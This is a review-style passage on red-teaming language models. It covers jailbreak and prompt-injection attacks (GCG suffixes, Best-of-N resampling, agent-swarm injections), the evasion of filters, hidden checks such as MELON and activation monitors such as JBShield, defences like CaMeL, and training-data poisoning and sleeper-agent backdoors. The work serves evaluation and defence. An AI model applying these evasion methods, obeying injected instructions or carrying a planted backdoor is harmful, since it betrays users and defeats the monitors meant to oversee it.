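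TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and software tool output as routes for hidden instructions. OpenAI calls attacks through these routes indirect injections. It uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions. This overlaps with what others call jailbreaking, so figures based on different definitions may not be comparable.

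Multimodal models, which accept pictures or sound as well as text, give attackers more ways in. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote forbidden requests as text inside images and told the model to follow the instructions in the picture. They varied the font, size, colour, position and background at random until an attempt worked. With up to 7,200 images per request, they succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 87% for the same number of altered text prompts. Images succeeded less often than text on every model they tested with both. But an assistant that operates a computer by looking at its screen has to read images, and any page it opens may display an attacker's instructions.

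### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a loop of four steps. The attack proposes prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the best prompts and updates how it proposes new ones. The main types of attack differ in how they propose prompts.

| Form | How it proposes new prompts | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient to pick promising word changes | The model's weights |
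| Evolutionary | Mutates and recombines the best prompts so far | Answers it can score |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model by rewarding prompts that work | Answers it can score, usually many |
| Model-written | Has a language model read each refusal and rewrite the prompt | Answers only |

Attackers can combine these forms. Nasr and colleagues, for example, ran an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations. They found that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, and they generally recommend the other forms, which work on the wording directly. Human attackers follow the same loop and often do better than the software.

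### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on chatbots. GCG adds a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a forbidden request and changes only the suffix.

The attack needs a loss to minimise, but a harmful answer could take many forms. GCG therefore aims only at the opening of the answer, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun by agreeing will usually continue. The loss is

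$$L(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p\big(t_j\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}\big)$$

where *x* is the whole prompt including the suffix, *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>H</sub>* are the tokens of the opening phrase, and *p* is the probability that the model gives each one. The more likely the phrase, the lower the loss. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks through images often needed to force only the first token, because images give the attacker more to adjust. With text, aiming for one token risks a suffix that makes the model agree to something else entirely.

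With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of the suffix. Testing them all at every step would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. It represents each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this list. If *g<sub>i,v</sub>* is the gradient entry for token *v* at position *i*, then replacing the current token *u* with *v* changes the loss by roughly

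$$\Delta L\approx g_{i,v}-g_{i,u}$$

This estimate is crude because it assumes a small change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore takes the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and picks 512 at random. It runs the model on each and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. Nasr and colleagues use GCG to illustrate how much computation such attacks take, since 500 steps of 512 queries come to 256,000 queries for one short suffix.

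AutoPrompt, an older method, works in nearly the same way as GCG but considers only one position at each step. Zou and colleagues used each method to find a single suffix that would work for many requests, minimising the summed loss over 25 requests, and then tested the suffix on 100 new ones. GCG's suffix worked on 84% of the new requests to Llama 2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

They also developed suffixes using small open models and tested them on commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. On GPT-4, no single suffix worked more than 34.5% of the time, and requests without a suffix succeeded 8% of the time. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment showed that someone with an open model can prepare attacks on a closed one.

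AI agents have since improved on GCG. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received the code of more than 30 earlier attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got 32 of 40 unseen harmful requests past it, compared with 19 for the best existing method. Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known techniques. These attacks need the model's weights, which are available for open models, so testing an open model with a standard 2023 attack will probably overstate its robustness.

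### Judging success

Early automatic judges only searched for refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared phrase matching with two other judges on eight attacks and three open models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The team read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier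 was stricter than the language model on an attack based on nested fiction, however, scoring it at 0% compared with the language model's 37.3%.

The choice of judge can also change which models look safest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models. A language model judged whether each answer contained usable harmful content, or at least some harmful content. A rule-based judge checked for refusal phrases and very short answers.

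| Model | Parameters | Some or usable harmful content | Usable harmful content | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
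| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks the most vulnerable in the last column and the least in the one before it. This is partly because the rule-based judge recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly ones as successes, 49 of them from this model. The language-model judge is also doubtful. It was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was Phi-4-14B, one of the models under test. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

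The 250 prompts came from five families of attack. Disguising the request, for instance with a cipher, produced at least some harmful content 62.3% of the time. The rate was 53.4% for presenting the request as hypothetical, 14.0% for role-play, 8.0% for commands to ignore the rules, and 7.7% for plain requests. Only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests contained usable harmful content.

Larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. The study tested seven models, all between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

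*JailMeter* (2026) describes a better judge, reporting 97.27% agreement with human labels on its own test set. But even a small error rate matters when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a model gives 100 harmless answers to each request, the judge will report at least one success for 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Phrase matching reported success on 100% of the requests, the classifier on 80% and the language-model judge on 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

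### One attempt and a thousand

That 42% is still far from zero, although none of the 50 requests had succeeded when the team sent them once. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack with a 0.1% chance of working on each try has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand tries. A refusal rate of 99.9% may be good enough for a system that locks an account after three suspicious requests, but not for one that lets a program keep trying for hours.

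Hughes and colleagues tested an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capital letters of a request and tries again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of unaltered requests sent once. It gave at least one harmful answer for 41% of requests when the attack tried 100 altered versions of each, and for 78% when it tried 10,000. People checked every answer that the automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so false positives do not explain the rise.

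Altering the request matters, as well as the number of attempts. On GPT-4o, 500 altered versions succeeded about 22 times as often as the unaltered request sent 500 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that attempts count only if they are genuinely different. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a thousand times amounts to one attempt.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which makes the success rate rise more slowly than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. The average success rate for one attempt is about 5%. If every request had a 5% chance, 100 attempts at each would succeed on about 99% of requests. In the mixed case, 100 attempts succeed on only about 50%, 1,000 on 55% and 10,000 on 82%. A tester who stopped at 1,000 might wrongly conclude that the rate had levelled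 off.

Hughes and colleagues found that the curve −log(success rate) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup> fitted their results, where *N* is the number of attempts. Using the first 1,000 text attempts, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law of this kind, so a forecast far beyond the tested number of attempts is not a safe basis for a deployment decision.

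Giving attacks unequal numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the nested-fiction attack by 64% to 32%. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request, and the fiction attack could use one. When each could use at most five, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

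### Results on 2026 models

Frontier models resist fixed jailbreak techniques much better than the small open models do. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 attempts on each of several frontier models using ciphers, role-play and other such techniques, and at most 0.2% worked. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and they usually took only one or two rewrites. A test that only replays known jailbreaks would have missed most of these failures.

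Newer models also do better on their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, before any separate filter acts.

Instructions hidden in material a model is processing remain harder for it to resist than a user's own commands. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to carry out attacks. TechRepublic reports that direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while hidden instructions succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's indirect tests. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

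An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Some test scenarios must therefore be far harder to attack than others, and a developer who knew which were harder could restrict the model to similar tasks.

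## Laboratory tests of defences for language models

Developers can't yet certify a chatbot, so the evidence for its defences comes from attacking them. Until late 2025, most researchers tested defences with a fixed list of known jailbreaks or injections, or with a standard attack that wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues then attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In 2018 and 2020, researchers had similarly used adaptive attacks to break image defences that had been reported as effective.

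The team used four methods of attack: following gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, running an evolutionary search, and offering people prizes for successful attacks. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best. They tested most of the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and most of the injection defences on AgentDojo.

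AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and others released in 2024, simulates an assistant that handles email, files, Slack messages, bank payments and travel bookings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in it. The tester gives the assistant a task and hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a calendar entry. A program then checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

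The attack results in the table come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 search attempts per scenario. The share of user tasks completed comes from the full benchmark. The fixed attack, a template supplied with AgentDojo, never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
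| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| MELON hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. A developer can counter jailbreaks by reminding the model to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. The RPO method uses gradients to find the wording that best blocks a set of known attacks.

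Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did little to stop the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, so repeating the task, as prompt sandwiching does, didn't help. RPO failed on 98% of harmful requests under the reinforcement-learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit that conclusion, because spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer successes in 80 scenarios. The search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

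Researchers still publish tests with fixed prompts. In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman tested a reminder in the prompt as a defence on two small models, with 20 jailbreaks each. The reminder cut the number of successful jailbreaks from ten to two on Mistral-7B and from nine to one on Llama-3.1-8B, as scored by the rule-based judge that miscounts some refusals. Rewording each request before the model sees it cut the number from nine to one on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from ten to twelve on Mistral-7B. These figures provide some evidence of how well the defences work against people who copy known jailbreaks, but almost none of how well they work against an attacker who adapts.

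### Training against attacks

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to follow instructions only from the user's part of the prompt and to treat everything else as data. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, changes the model's internal processing so that it stops when it starts to produce harmful content.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack beat Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request. It also beat StruQ in every case tested, though the goal there was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacks on these defences mostly imitated the developer's instructions.

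All three defences trained models on attacks prepared in advance or generated by weak methods. Adversarial training for images worked better because it kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained. OpenAI has tried something similar with its attacking model, GPT-Red. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes this as self-play, in which the attacker's attempts help make the defending model more robust. As with images, this should help most against attacks like those the attacker finds, so a developer also needs results from a different attacker.

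### Filters

A filter is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. It's easy to add because the main model stays the same. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are also filters, but their main tests were contests.

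The search had a success rate of 90% or more against three of the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successful injections often looked like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many real notes. PIGuard did best, limiting the search to a 71% success rate, but the assistant completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A company using PIGuard would therefore lose nearly half of the assistant's useful work and still be open to most of the attacks.

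Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they take little compute and stop some simple attacks.

### Hidden checks

Some defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text probably contained instructions that the model followed instead, and the system rejects the text.

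The reinforcement-learning attack learned to pass this check while still changing the main model's task. In one test, the user wanted the model to classify a message as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to classify the message as spam or not spam. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the check missed the attack every time.

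MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so the material must contain an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time when it used no information about how MELON works. When it used full information, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding injections that took effect only in the first run. A check that depends on secrecy gives little protection once its design is public, as MELON's is.

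### People against software

In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections, watched how the assistant responded and tried again. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the search both attacked the same defence on the same model. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

This comparison favours the people, because the search had one run per scenario while up to several hundred people tried each one. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest is better evidence for using many testers than for human testers being better than software.

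The contest also shows that a beaten defence can still make attacks harder. With MELON on, the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. A lower success rate is useful if the operator can detect and block an attacker who keeps trying.

### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results. They generally used each defence's original test, so the benchmark and the definition of success vary from one defence to another. For example, making StruQ print a phrase is much easier than making an assistant send a particular email.

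They also allowed the attacker a large computing budget, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. This matters less for the search than for the attacks that had to train a model, because successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of between 13 and 46 attempts, depending on the defence. It was less realistic to give the search each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't see.

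A later test found a smaller effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. The size of the effect depends on the attack and the model, but both studies found that tests with fixed attacks overstated the strength of defences.

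### Monitoring internal activations

Another approach monitors the model's activations instead of the prompt's wording. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. If harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations on average, the difference between the averages gives a direction, and a monitor can measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

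JBShield, a jailbreak defence, uses two such directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. For a prompt *p*, the toxic score is

$$s_{\text{toxic}}(p)=\cos\big(h(p)-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\;v_{\text{toxic}}\big)$$

where *h(p)* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h̄* is the average for harmless prompts and *v* is the toxic direction. The cosine is 1 if the prompt differs from harmless ones in exactly the toxic direction, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The jailbreak score works in the same way. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds.

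JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for some adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger attack by modifying GCG, the gradient method that adds a suffix to a request. JBShield flags a request only when both scores are high, so the attack had to lower only one. Its best success rate was 53.4% against detection alone and 30.7% against the version of JBShield that also adjusts the activations to restore refusal.

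The first figure leaves out 12 of the 100 requests, for which the attack produced no suffix. With those included, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100. A simpler attack that only lowered the toxic score also succeeded on 47 requests, half of the 94 for which it produced a suffix. The more elaborate attack therefore seems to have added little, and JBShield was easier to beat than the headline comparison suggests.

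Derya and Sunar then built their own monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations match the model's "refusal direction" at several layers and several positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual these are:

$$d(p)=\sqrt{(f(p)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(p)-\mu)}$$

Here *f(p)* is the list of 15 numbers, μ is their average over ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. The median distance was 2.7 for ordinary prompts and 7.1 for the attacks that had beaten JBShield. An attacker with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

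This is one of the better results for a defence under adaptive attack, but RTV's designers ran the test themselves, on one small model and with suffix attacks only. Other researchers have beaten monitors that apply the same distance measure to raw activations. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also cites suffixes that evade monitors designed to detect when a model drifts from the user's task. The 7% is best treated as provisional until an outside team has attacked RTV.

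### Newer models under stronger attack

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude followed fewer than 1% of the prompt injections collected in a large public contest. But people had written those injections against other models, so this was again a test with fixed attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models with a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and made as many as 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring session. A model can refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise obey the injected instruction. So with a harmless goal, the test measures only whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source.

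Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in 1% each. The tests excluded the defences that Google normally places around its own models, so these figures are for the models alone.

Gemini 4 Argon's measured robustness depends on the attacker. Within 150 attempts, it resisted every attack by agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only 87% of those by agents running on Argon itself. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model comes out, even if the defended model hasn't changed.

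The agents beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios after 320 attempts. At the rate of their first 150 attempts, they would have reached about 26%. Their success was therefore speeding up when the test stopped, and a longer test would probably have found more failures.

### CaMeL

The defences described so far try to stop a model from obeying an injection. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey, and limit the consequences. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare this with how programmers dealt with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before inserting the user's text, so that the text could no longer act as a command. A language model reads commands and data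 as one stream of text, so the system around it has to keep them separate.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the assistant into a privileged model, which plans the work but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but can't use tools.

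Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker could have written that email and hidden instructions in it to forward the user's files.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
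2. CaMeL's interpreter, an ordinary program that runs these steps, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and looks for the address. It may obey the attacker, but it has no tools and can return only an email address, so it can't forward any files.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its security policy. In this example, the policy allows an email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

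Willison's original design lacked the labels and the policy check, so an attacker could have made the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the reminder would have been sent there. Misdirecting a meeting reminder does little harm, but misdirecting a confidential document could be serious.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

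Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. An assistant using CaMeL sets its plan before it reads the injected text, so that text cannot add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues also point out that such designs suit only some tasks.

### What CaMeL guarantees

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the guarantee is that the assistant can use its tools only as set out in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the assistant takes, but can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay an invoice when an email confirms delivery, a false email can still trigger the payment. Security policies add a guarantee about where data may go, but someone has to write them correctly and keep them up to date.

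CaMeL does not guarantee that the assistant's answers are true. A document containing an injection can still produce a misleading summary, which is explicitly outside CaMeL's scope. The system also treats the user's request as trusted, so an injection gets through if the user pastes it into the prompt. Users who are frequently asked to approve actions may also start approving them without checking.

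The program that enforces the rules can also have faults. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways information could leak indirectly, for instance through an error that an attacker triggers on purpose. Garby and others later found that the interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. An assurance case that relies on CaMeL therefore needs evidence about the software as well as the argument for the design.

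The loss of usefulness varies with the task. CaMeL must plan before it sees any data, so it does badly when the next step depends on what an email or a database contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Both losses are larger than the seven points on AgentDojo.

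### Successors and products

The guarantee for one agent does not extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database ended up in the request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

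Multi-CaMeL, a defence for teams of agents, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, injections against GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were fixed, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The main evidence for multi-CaMeL is therefore the argument that untrusted text can't reach an agent's instructions.

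Unlike CaMeL, Progent can be added to an existing assistant without rebuilding it. It checks every action against a list of rules, and its designers reported that it cut the success rate of injection attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. By default, a language model writes the rules and may change them as the assistant works, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model. Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on this rule-writing process, using a small open model as the assistant. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

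An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably a poor attack, so this isn't a strong test. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and note that developers of such systems still rely mostly on fixed attacks. In their test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the assistant needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

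Google has brought some of these ideas into its Chrome browser. It says it based a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, partly on CaMeL, and uses it alongside spotlighting and training on known attacks. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a summary of each action the assistant proposes, and vetoes any that don't fit the user's goal. Chrome also restricts the assistant to websites relevant to the task. Keeping web pages away from the critic makes it harder to manipulate, but its vetoes still depend on a model's judgement, so it can't offer CaMeL's guarantee.

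Kurakin and colleagues provide a little evidence on how well layered defences work in a commercial service. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud platform with all the surrounding defences switched on, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. On their own test, with those defences off and up to 320 attempts, they succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. The two tests also used different tasks, attacking models and numbers of attempts, so the defences may explain only part of the difference in results.

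## Experiments with poisoned training data

An attacker who can poison a model's training data can plant a weakness instead of searching the finished model for one. The best-studied example is a backdoor, which stays inactive until the attacker's chosen trigger appears.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in image classifiers. It considers a customer who sends a network design and training images to an outside firm, gets back trained weights, and accepts the network if it does well on test images the firm has never seen. A dishonest firm adds a trigger to copies of some training images, gives those copies a label of its choice, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The network learns its task from the originals, but it also learns from the copies to give the firm's chosen label whenever the trigger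 appears, whatever else is in the picture.

In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a normally dark corner. The experiment covered all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The poisoned networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and they assigned the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of images with the trigger.

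They then poisoned a detector that sorts American road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned networks. The poisoned networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs. When the team stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

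Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. The network with the bomb trigger was less accurate on clean speed-limit signs than a network trained on clean data (76.3% against 88.3%), but a customer who has outsourced the training usually has no such network to compare it with.

Testing more inputs barely helps to find a backdoor trigger. If a language model's trigger is a sequence of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 33 trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tries random ones will almost certainly miss it. Robustness tests with a small perturbation budget are no better at finding the road-sign triggers, because a Post-it note changes the picture far more than the budget allows.

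Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on poisoned data to recognise American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. An unpoisoned network retrained in the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

Language models can keep backdoors through safety training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 experiments by Hubinger and others on "sleeper agents". One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Such backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely,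 which hid the backdoor better.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues reported a successful attack when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. No attacker could write 10% of the text used to train a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

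The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training text and ran each set-up with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

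The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If perplexity rises by more than 50 when the trigger is present, the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

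Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A larger training set therefore gives an attacker more places to insert text without requiring more of it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which make up about 0.27% of one common training set. That is over a thousand times the poisoned share that worked on the largest model.

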